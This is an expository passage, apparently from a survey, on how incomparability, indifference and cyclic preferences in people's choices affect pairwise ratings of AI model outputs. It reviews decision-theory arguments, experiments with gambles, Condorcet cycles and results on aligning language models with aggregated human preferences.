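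Now suppose she knows the chance of a verb is exactly one third but isn't sure how cautious to be. If she goes by average payoff, the first gamble is better, at $10.00 against $9.67. If her utility is the logarithm of the payoff, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain, the second is better, because it is worth as much to her as a certain $9.62 and the first only as much as a certain $7.32. On Aumann's account, she cannot rank the gambles in this case either.

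If the set of weights includes every weight from 0 to 1, one output beats another only when it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. This *Pareto* ordering leaves too many pairs unranked. Wang points out that it cannot rank preventing the Holocaust against having a piece of cake if the two serve different objectives. It also cannot distinguish incomparability from indifference. One shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another cannot rank them. The Pareto ordering leaves the pair unranked for both shoppers, because each bundle has more of one fruit.

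Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish the two states by adding up the evidence for each option separately. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities. If the total evidence on both sides is small, she is indifferent. If the total is large but neither side has a clear lead, she is in conflict. Suppose the woman gives practicality and gentleness equal weight and needs a lead of at least a quarter of the total evidence. For A against B, the evidence is 1 on each side, so she is in conflict. For A+ against B, it is 1.1 to 1, a lead of only 5% of the total, so she is still in conflict. For A+ against A, it is 0.1 to 0, and she prefers A+ provided that 0.1 is enough to matter to her.

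This explains why a tie between two near-identical drafts differs from a tie between A and B, although both have a score difference of zero. However, the model classifies every pair with strong and evenly balanced reasons as a conflict, even pairs that someone has weighed and found exactly equal.

### What an unrankable pair might be

Philosophers agree more about the test than about what it detects. Joseph Raz took its result at face value in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that for some pairs of options, neither is better, they are not equally good, and there is no further fact about how they compare. On his view, we can use reason to rule out worse options, but not to choose between the two that remain.

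Ruth Chang objects that such options can still be comparable. Her argument, adapted to this case, starts with a gentle but dreadful output that tells the woman to do nothing and hope for the best. Output A is clearly better than that, so the two are comparable. We then improve the gentle output in small steps until it becomes B. No single step seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B must be comparable too. But neither is better and they are not equal, so Chang concludes that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls *parity*. The weak point is the claim about small steps, because similar reasoning would show that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

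John Broome attributes the difficulty to *vagueness*. If versions of A range from terrible to superb, the worst are clearly worse than B and the best are clearly better, but no exact version marks the change. Broome argues that for versions in the middle, it is neither true nor false that they are better than B, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. A small improvement usually leaves a version in this middle range, so it doesn't settle the comparison.

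The remaining possibility is *ignorance*, where one output is better or they are equally good, but the woman doesn't know which is true. She can be certain that A+ is better than A and still not know whether either is better than B. Wang reports that only a minority of philosophers think all hard choices are of this kind. He argues that Sartre's student could have known exactly what each option would achieve and still found the choice hard. A defender of the ignorance view can reply that the student would still not have known how much each result mattered.

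A person can be uncertain about outcomes and still have a preference. If the woman could put exact probabilities on her father's possible reactions and exact values on each one, she could choose the output with the better average result. Gaps in preference appear when those probabilities or values are imprecise, as in Bewley's and Aumann's representations.

A set of utility functions is compatible with most of these views. Its members could be the standards that leave two options incomparable, the possible ways to make a vague word precise, or a person's guesses about the true values. Answers to comparisons therefore can't show which view is right, although new facts should settle more pairs if ignorance is the cause. Scholars also disagree about whether incomplete preferences are rational, partly because they might expose a person to a series of losing trades. Experiments address the simpler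 question of whether people have such preferences.

### Letting people decline to choose

*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005), the abstract of a doctoral dissertation, explains why a forced choice cannot reveal indecision. Whichever option an undecided person picks, someone with complete preferences could have picked it too. Experimenters therefore have to offer another answer and give people a reason to use it honestly.

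Nielsen and Rigotti did this online with over 1,300 people, 639 of them in the main sample. Participants compared gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, they could say that they ranked one gamble above the other, ranked both exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm used the answers to estimate each person's tastes and choose a gamble for them in a decision they never saw. It ignored pairs marked "don't know", just as Christiano and colleagues kept such pairs out of their database, so participants could withhold answers they didn't want the algorithm to use.

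In the main sample, 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons received that answer. They gave it 3.3 times in 50 comparisons on average, and one person gave it 17 times. Participants reported indifference slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between a tie and not knowing. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. On a chart of the two payoffs, the gambles people could not rank against the $14-or-$2 gamble were on average 9.2 dollars away from it in a straight line, while those they ranked equal to it were 6.0 dollars away. Large trade-offs were apparently harder to judge than small ones.

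Doubt about the odds explained little of why people couldn't rank some pairs. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one such pair, against 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers ran the experiment with known probabilities, the share was 37%, almost the same as in the main sample. This suggests that the difficulty came mostly from people's attitudes to risk, as in Aumann's version, rather than from their beliefs.

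With 200 new participants and more complex questions, the share who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. But the researchers had also hidden some of the payoffs. In one question, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb, and each paid an unknown amount if it was. 36% of participants said they didn't know how to rank these gambles, and 51% called them equal. In two other questions, the payoffs were complicated formulas with unknown quantities, and about half the participants declined to rank them. The missing information would have settled some of these comparisons, so the 76% figure largely reflects ignorance and doesn't show how often people can't rank options when they know everything relevant.

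Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, effectively ran a small-improvement test with money. Participants chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their colour was drawn. They knew the contents of urn A but not urn B. Over 21 decisions, the number of winning balls in urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five, while urn B stayed the same. In each decision, participants could also let a random device choose the urn.

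Someone who puts urn B's chance of winning at exactly 40% should be indifferent only when urn A has 40 winning balls. At 45 she should choose urn A, and at 35 urn B. Standard theories with complete preferences therefore predict that people will use the random device at most once. But 17 of the 35 people in the main analysis (48%) used it at least twice. Another 20 people were excluded for choosing an obviously inferior option in the first or last decision, but the pattern was much the same when they were included.

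In another experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a guaranteed payment of €7.50 to check for mistakes and unnoticed differences. Only 10% of participants used the random device more than once. If people had been careless or unable to tell 40 winning balls from 45, they should have used it repeatedly here too.

A further experiment raised the prize for urn B to €20. With the original prizes, someone who thinks urn B's chance of winning is between 33% and 47% cannot rank the urns when urn A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. With the higher prize, she cannot rank them when urn A has between 45 and 60, if she values money in proportion to its amount. Participants did use the random device more often at higher numbers of winning balls, and the increase was statistically significant at 55 and 60.

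In both experiments with urn B, the random option was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns". Many people evidently chose it when they were not indifferent in the strict sense, and the researchers could tell only because they had varied one of the options. A tie button on a leaderboard has the same problem, but the leaderboard can't detect it because voters aren't shown a slightly improved answer afterwards.

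The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also concludes that about half the participants fit a version of Bewley's theory. But some of the choices may instead reflect a taste for randomising, since splitting the chances between a known and an unknown urn protects people against the worst case. The control experiment can't rule this out, because a certain payment offers no unknown odds to hedge against. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, the published study attributes some of the randomising to a taste for it.

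A method that lets people choose more than one option can separate indifference from indecision without asking about either. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) had participants make 50 decisions from different menus and select as many options as they liked. One group could also postpone a choice at a small expected cost. Under the method's theory, a person who is indifferent between two options selects both or neither whenever they appear together, while a person who cannot compare them never selects either when the other is available and may postpone the choice instead.

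Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that came closest to each person's decisions. Ordinary utility maximisation best explained the decisions of 33% of participants, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. The other 45% remained unclassified because none of the models fitted their decisions well.

Other experiments disagree on whether incomplete preferences help explain people's choices. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants chose between headsets, and some could pay a small fee to decide later. About 35% of them did so at least once, and a model with incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behaviour better than ordinary rational choice did. But the economist Bouacida found that complete preferences could explain 40% of the choices in his experiment, and that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more. Letting preferences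 depend on which options were offered could explain 96%. He also found widespread indifference.

The measured rates also vary with the method. In the experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of people showed indecision when the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". The share was 87% when participants had to answer but could mark the answer as unsure. Given this gap, it makes little sense to look for a single rate of incomparability, even for gambles.

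Most of the evidence is against the idea that people decline to choose mainly to save effort. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took 10.5 seconds on average to say "don't know" and 8.8 seconds to state a preference, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Of those who said "don't know", 75% later explained that they had not known which gamble they preferred. Postponing a choice cost money in two of the other experiments. Still, "don't know" can reflect a lack of understanding as well as a conflict of values, and people who settle hard cases with a rule of thumb may never report them. The number of declined comparisons can therefore overstate incomparability for some people and understate it for others.

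### Making the same people choose

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also compared every pair without the options "the same" and "don't know". The instructions told them to pick the answer that fitted best if they were unsure. The order was random, so about half of them probably saw this version first.

Cycles and other violations of transitivity were more common when people were forced to choose. They made up 4.0% of the forced choices but 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated freely. Counting violations that involve indifference raises the second figure to 3.3%, but the difference remains statistically significant.

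The data suggest that incomparability and indifference can explain fewer of the violations under forced choice than the one third or so that Nielsen and Rigotti report. Of the violations, 29% involved a pair that the same person had called equal or unrankable when free to do so, but so did 22% of the cases without a violation. If these pairs had led to violations at the same rate as the rest, they would have produced about 20 violations for every 71 others, rather than 29. The excess is about 9 in every 100 violations. Forcing people to choose did make their answers less coherent, but most of the incoherence arose among pairs that they had been willing to rank.

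When forced to choose, people also reversed their freely stated strict preferences between gambles 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals come from gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. On that reading, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. In support, they show that the pairs with the most reversals were also the pairs that other people most often declined to rank, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83.

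The 98% figure is hard to accept. Some of the pairs included a gamble that paid more whatever happened, and participants freely stated a preference for it only 89% of the time. No conflict between payoffs can explain the other 11%, so carelessness could also account for many of the reversals. The correlations don't rule out random error, because people who choose with some random error will also reverse their choices most often on the hardest pairs. Reversals are better treated as a sign of difficulty than as a count of incomparable pairs.

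Forced answers can also depend on how someone asks the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes two methods that should give the same result. In one, a person chooses between two options. In the other, called *matching*, she adjusts one option until it is as good as the other. Suppose the woman says that B would need a gentleness of 3.5 to match A. B's actual gentleness is 3, so she should choose A. But she might well pick B when choosing directly. Psychologists have found systematic disagreements of this kind, and one explanation is that people have no settled preference between such options and form one when asked.

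A forced answer may still have value. Wang agrees with Chang that people can sometimes resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning any new facts, and so come to prefer an option they did not prefer before. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose learned their own preferences during the experiment, as their choices began to catch up in consistency with those of people who could postpone. Someone who labels hundreds of pairs may similarly develop a policy for trading candour against gentleness. Her later labels would then be consistent, but they would reflect a policy the task led her to adopt.

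How people settle hard cases affects what a system learns from them. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when they were indifferent or conflicted. Some chose at random, some leaned towards one side, and some followed a single priority and ignored the rest. A program that did not account for this behaviour estimated the weights of their priorities less accurately, by a large margin on some measures and a modest one on others. When the simulated people could report indecision instead, the program needed considerably fewer questions, even if they gave the same answer for indifference and conflict. Reporting indecision is informative because it shows that the reasons on the two sides are close to balanced or that neither matters much.

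*Indecision Modeling* (2020) likewise gives people a single answer for indecision, alongside a preference for either option. It calls preferences complete because everyone gives exactly one of the three answers, but this describes only the responses. A person who cannot rank two options can give the indecision answer, and her preferences are still incomplete in Aumann's sense.

### From gambles to texts

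Gambles make good test cases because each is fully described by two amounts of money, and the experimenter can easily make one slightly but clearly better. If some people cannot rank even these, there is little reason to assume they can rank every pair of essays. People had the most trouble ranking gambles that were far apart, so pairs like A and B, which give different kinds of advice, should be harder to rank than two similar drafts.

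However, these rates do not carry over to model outputs. The 3% figure comes from gambles that the researchers chose partly because they expected them to be hard to rank. Two outputs may differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, which should create more conflicts. But in many comparisons one output is plainly wrong, or both come from similar models and say nearly the same thing. Raters' instructions can also settle a conflict for them, for example by putting truthfulness above helpfulness. A person choosing a gamble will receive the money, while a rater often judges an answer to somebody else's question and bears none of the consequences.

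Decisions about kidney transplants are closer to the woman's problem in that they set different values against each other. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between patients. One person had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependant, and another who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. The researchers found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 they found signs in two or more of the three choices. These signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in careful speech, so the figures are probably an upper limit on how many people were unable to choose.

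Experimenters could run the small-improvement test directly on texts. They would take pairs that a rater had called tied, correct a clear flaw in one output, and confirm that the rater preferred the corrected version to the original. They would then ask her to compare the corrected version with the other output. If most ties came from equality, the corrected version should usually win. A second correction would help rule out differences too small to notice as the cause of any remaining ties.

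Forced choices could provide similar evidence if the same person answered each question many times, with enough other work in between to forget her earlier answers. Suppose she picks A+ over A 90% of the time and splits evenly between A and B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B the same score, so it predicts that she will also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, the improvement that is obvious when she compares A+ with A has almost no effect when she compares A+ with B. The kind of random error Bradley-Terry assumes cannot produce this result, but a model in which similar outputs are easier to compare could.

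Pooled votes from many people would not be enough to show incomparability. If half of them firmly preferred candid advice and the other half gentle advice, the votes would also split evenly between A and B. Removing a repeated sentence from A would change few of their minds, even though each person could rank every pair.

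## Cycles in one person's choices

A person may prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences then form a cycle, so she can choose within each pair but can't rank all three. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles since the 1950s, mostly in choices between gambles. They have found many but still disagree about how many reflect real preferences rather than mistakes.

### Two rules that produce cycles

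On a single scale, differences too small to notice produce ties but never cycles, as Luce showed with his semiorder. Cycles can appear when a second quality breaks the ties. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the applicant with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one.

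The woman with the ageing father might judge outputs in the same way. Suppose she goes by practicality when two outputs differ on it by more than one point, and by gentleness when they don't. Three new outputs have these scores:

| Output | Practicality | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 2 |

D and E are only one point apart on practicality, which she can overlook, so she picks D, the gentler of the two. She picks E over F for the same reason. But D and F are two points apart, which is too much for her to overlook, so she picks F, the more practical one.

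The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described another route to a cycle in 1959. Take the sets {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Draw one number at random from each of two sets, and the higher number wins. Each contest has nine equally likely outcomes:

- {2, 4, 9} beats {1, 6, 8} in five of them, because 9 beats all three numbers while 2 and 4 each beat only the 1.
- {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7} in five, because 8 beats all three numbers and 6 beats 3 and 5.
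- {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9} in five, because 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2.

Each set therefore beats the next with probability 5/9, although all three have the same average. The preferences of someone who always picks the option more likely to come out ahead will form a cycle. Choosing this way can be sensible. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, imagine a bonus for the broker whose portfolio earns the most over a year. A broker with one rival should want the portfolio that will probably beat the rival's, even if only by a small margin.

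### Tversky's experiment

Tversky built five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table, and by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

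Eighteen Harvard students took a short pretest, and he invited back the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student saw each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times, mixed with other gambles that made earlier answers harder to remember. They had to pick one gamble from each pair, and in each session they played one of their choices for real money.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky tested *weak stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated it. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, whereas random answers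 should have produced about as many in the opposite direction.

In an interview afterwards, one participant described the threshold rule almost exactly. He did not think it could make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

How often choices form cycles depends on the spacing of the options as well as on the people choosing. Tversky gave 36 other students a short test with three sets of gambles, and 13 of them showed the cyclic pattern on the original set. Only 6 did so when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

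Statisticians have also disagreed about how many of the original eight violated the condition. Tversky's test identified five. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in his test and confirmed only one. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that more accurate methods now identify three violators, and that a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against the condition for six.

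The threshold rule may not be the right explanation either. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of this family. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, and found that a different model did better for about 20% of participants. In that model, people always weigh the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in prize, but a large difference can count for more or less than the small differences that make it up combined.

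### Switching between rankings

Tversky's test assumes that a person has one set of preferences and that their majority choices reveal it. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenges this with a story about Jim, a doctoral student who always offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

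Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity because she always picks the place nearer to the room where she teaches that day.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive on each day. The cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days, just as one can appear when a pollster combines the choices of different voters (see the next section). A rater who feels practical in the morning and sympathetic in the afternoon could produce a cycle in the same way.

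Regenwetter and colleagues propose a *mixture model* instead. At any moment a person has some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change between one question and the next. The chance that she chooses x over y is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y. This allows Jim's adviser her cycle, but it still rules out some patterns. Whenever x is above y and y is above z, x must also be above z. If x is above y on 90% of occasions, and y above z on 90%, the exceptions can cover at most 20% of occasions, so x must be above z at least 80% of the time. In general,

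P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

This is the *triangle inequality*. Jim's adviser just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90%, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70%. Bob's adviser looks more sensible and satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce his choices.

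With five options or fewer, a set of forced-choice probabilities fits the mixture model if and only if every triangle inequality holds. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Two of the 54 sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

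They also explain why a count of cycles is a poor measure of how intransitive someone is. Suppose a person choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cyclic triple (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100, one for each number in between. Either way, reversing one pair would make her preferences transitive. Likewise, in their data, the two significant violations came with 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while twelve other sets of choices had more than 29 and no significant violation.

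Forced choice can also produce cycles without any cyclic preference. When someone compares three outputs in pairs, the three choices can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles. Someone who cannot rank any of the outputs, and so picks at random, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

However, failing to reject a transitive model is weak support for it. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly chosen non-transitive patterns, and their test detected 77% of them. Most such patterns are probably far from transitive, so the test may miss subtler cycles more often. Ranyard and colleagues report that Bayesian analyses, which compare the transitive model with an unrestricted one, found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants across four replications of Tversky's experiment.

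### Separating errors from preferences

The triangle inequality also does not allow for mistakes in a person's answers. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows how this can mislead. Suppose someone ranks x above y above z, but answers wrongly 10% of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 30% of the time on x against z. She will choose x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 70%, the same rates as Bob's adviser. Her choices violate the inequality even though her preferences are transitive and never change.

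The test can also miss cycles. Suppose a person spends a third of her time in one cycle, a third in the opposite cycle and a third in the ranking x, y, z. The two cycles cancel out, so she chooses x over y, y over z and x over z two thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, although she is in a cycle most of the time.

One remedy is to repeat each question within a short session and look at the whole pattern of answers. Birnbaum assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session, so any change of answer is an error. If someone makes an error with probability e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% rate of changed answers implies a 10% error rate. Researchers can then use the error rates to estimate how often each true pattern occurs, including the cyclic ones.

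Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between gambles modelled on Steinhaus and Trybula's puzzle, and later asked them the same questions again. In one set of three, each prize had a one-in-three chance:

- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 whatever happened.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

X is likely to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X. About 60% of the answers on this set formed a cycle. Random picks would give 25%, and a person who drew a new transitive ranking for every question could produce at most one third. The average over the ten main sets was 26.5%, compared with 6% for a control set of a more familiar kind.

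People rarely picked the probable winner, though. On the set above, 101 of the 119 cycles ran in the opposite direction, with people choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Over all ten sets, the opposite direction was nearly three times as common. This pattern fits theories of regret, in which a large gap between what someone gets and what she could have had carries disproportionate weight.

The cycles also persisted when participants answered the same questions again. In 366 cases out of 1,000, a participant gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of those repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. The half of the participants who changed their answers least had more cycles than the other half, whereas careless answering would tend to produce the opposite.

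Birnbaum's later estimates, which correct for error, are lower and vary widely. For Butler and Pogrebna's data, he estimates that 18% of patterns were true cycles. He then took the four sets with the most cycles and had 22 students answer each question 60 times. On average, 14% of their patterns were true cycles. Seven of the 22 were intransitive at least part of the time, but only one followed the probable-winner rule almost throughout. Another began with mostly transitive answers but came to follow the probable-winner cycle, repeating it without exception in the last eight sessions. This person's overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality on all four sets, so that test would have missed the cycle.

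Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gave the same four sets to 220 students, and the estimate fell to about 3%. He offers several possible reasons: the smaller group may have been unrepresentative, the new study mixed in some questions of a different kind, and in the longer study the cycles often emerged only after many sessions. If the last explanation is right, some of the most stable cycles are habits that people form during a repetitive task. That would matter for professional raters, who also answer hundreds of similar questions.

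### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to separate noise from preference. Their method relies on the well-established findings that people make more errors and take longer to answer when two options are close in appeal, so errors should tend to be slow.

Suppose someone chooses x over y in 12 of 20 trials. That alone might be noise. The method sets a time limit, counts only the answers given within it, and checks whether x is at least level with y. It repeats this for every possible limit. If x is never behind and is ahead at some point, the method concludes that she really prefers x. If her quickest answers favour y, it draws no conclusion, even though x won overall. In symbols, the condition is

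P(x over y) × F(x, t) ≥ P(y over x) × F(y, t) for every time t

where F(x, t) is the share of her choices of x that took no longer than t. A cycle counts as genuine only if every preference in it passes.

The example of Jim's adviser shows how this method handles changing rankings. On Mondays and Fridays she ranks the alumni centre just above the library. On Wednesdays the library is the nearest place and the alumni centre the farthest, so choosing between them should be her easiest and fastest choice. Her quickest answers will then favour the library, and the method won't report a cycle.

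Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people answered each question 48 times, and in the second, 30 people answered each question 20 times. The researchers examined every loop of gambles that could form a cycle. They could establish all the preferences in about 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of those loops, an average of 19.2% in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second were cycles.

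They also checked the cycles that appeared in people's majority choices. The method confirmed 19.2% of them in the first experiment (the same figure by coincidence) and 39.6% in the second, and left the rest undecided. Multiplying the averages suggests that confirmed cycles made up roughly 4% of all loops in the first experiment and 6 to 8% in the second. These are minimum figures, because some of the undecided cycles may be genuine.

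The researchers say that no account based on transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This claim holds only if speed reflects strength of preference in the same way throughout. If Jim's adviser answered equally fast every day, the alumni centre would lead the library at every time limit, and the other two pairs would also pass. The method would then find a cycle in someone who had a transitive ranking each day. Still, the method's results match the repeated-choice studies' finding that some cycles are not random error.

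### The money pump

Many philosophers and economists think that cyclic preferences are irrational even if people have them. Their best-known argument is the *money pump*. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a cent to swap any option for one she prefers. She starts with A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a cent, and she accepts. She then accepts B in exchange for C and a cent, and finally A in exchange for B and a cent. She now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

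One reply is that if she knows all three offers in advance, she can stop the pump by reasoning backwards. Once she holds B she will swap it for A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A. She prefers C to A, so she refuses the second offer and keeps C. She has then paid only one cent, for a swap she wanted. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 that a trader can still exploit someone with foresight by continuing to make new offers after she refuses.

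Others object to how the argument describes the options. For a broker who wants to beat a rival, a portfolio's value depends on the alternative. "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are then different prospects, and her preferences among them need not form a cycle. But this objection can excuse almost any inconsistent choice unless there is some limit on which differences count. The broker has a good reason to treat the two prospects as different, since her bonus depends on the comparison, whereas someone who simply wants the best advice for her father does not.

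A more practical reply is that few people meet such a trader, and they could change their preferences if they did. Tversky's participants were sure that their choices were transitive and might well have corrected a cycle if he had shown them one. Birnbaum knew of no study that properly separated errors from preferences when testing whether larger prizes make people more transitive. In any case, the argument concerns what people ought to prefer. Even if a trader could exploit a rater, the rater can still have cyclic preferences, and a score will misrepresent those preferences.

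### How common stable cycles are

Most people's preferences are transitive most of the time. In experiments with gambles, stable cycles probably make up a few percent of triples, with a minority of people producing most of them. The estimates of 14 to 18% come from gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles or from studies that repeated the same questions dozens of times. Even Birnbaum's 3% comes from sets he selected because they had produced many cycles before. Nielsen and Rigotti did not design their gambles to produce cycles, and they found violations in only a few percent of cases, even when participants had to choose and without correcting for error.

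The rate for texts could be higher, because texts differ in many more ways than gambles do, so rules like Tversky's have more chances to produce cycles. It could also be lower, because people may form an overall impression of each text and compare those impressions, which would keep their choices transitive. We can't tell which from ordinary preference data, because a rater seldom compares the same three outputs in all three pairs, let alone more than once. If cycles are common in pooled comparisons of outputs, individual raters with stable cyclic preferences are unlikely to be the main cause.

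## Cycles produced by combining people or criteria

Majority choices can form a cycle even if everyone who took part ranks the outputs consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described how this happens in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank the outputs for the woman with the ageing father:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
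| Third | C | A | B |

The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Jim's adviser produced the same pattern with three days in place of three annotators.

One person can also produce a cycle by treating criteria as voters. Suppose she judges outputs on practicality, gentleness and brevity, and picks whichever of two outputs is better on more of them. From best to worst, the outputs rank A, B, C on practicality; B, C, A on gentleness; and C, A, B on brevity. So A beats B on practicality and brevity, B beats C on practicality and gentleness, and C beats A on gentleness and brevity.

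The cycle would disappear if she scored the outputs on each criterion and added up the scores, because each output would then have a single total. But adding up the scores requires exact weights for the criteria, and she may not have them.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in majority comparisons. The three annotators have no Condorcet winner, so whichever output a developer chooses, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

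### How likely a cycle is

Three outputs can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators who each pick a ranking at random have 216 equally likely combinations. The cycle above appears only if each of its three steps (A over B, B over C, C over A) gets at least two votes, for a total of at least six. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the steps, so each annotator must agree with exactly two and disagree with a different one. This requires each annotator to hold a different one of the three rankings in the table, and there are six ways to assign them. The opposite cycle can also arise in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%. This probability rises slowly towards 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

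Cycles become much more likely as the number of options grows. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Beyond Arrow* that three random rankings produce at least one cycle 32% of the time with five options and 86% of the time with nine. Nine options contain 84 trios, each with a one-in-18 chance of being cyclic, so on average between four and five trios are cyclic.

Random rankings exaggerate how much people disagree, and some kinds of agreement rule out cycles. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues restate a condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966. Of any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second or nobody ranks last. If an odd number of people have strict rankings that meet this condition, their majority choices are transitive.

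For example, the annotators might all place the outputs on a line from A, the most candid, to B, the gentlest, with C in between, and each prefer outputs closer to her own ideal. Nobody would then rank C last, so no cycle could form, however strongly they disagreed about candour. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, each output comes first for one person, second for another and last for the third.

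### Many outputs and few annotators

A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs for one prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under certain assumptions some of them will almost certainly form a cycle. With n outputs and at least three annotators,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

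where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as outputs are added.

A rough calculation for three annotators with random rankings shows why. If the outputs are divided into separate trios, each trio has a one-in-18 chance of being cyclic, and the trios are independent because they share no outputs. For n outputs, the chance that none of these trios is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 0.3% for 300 outputs. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is even lower, because this calculation ignores the overlapping trios.

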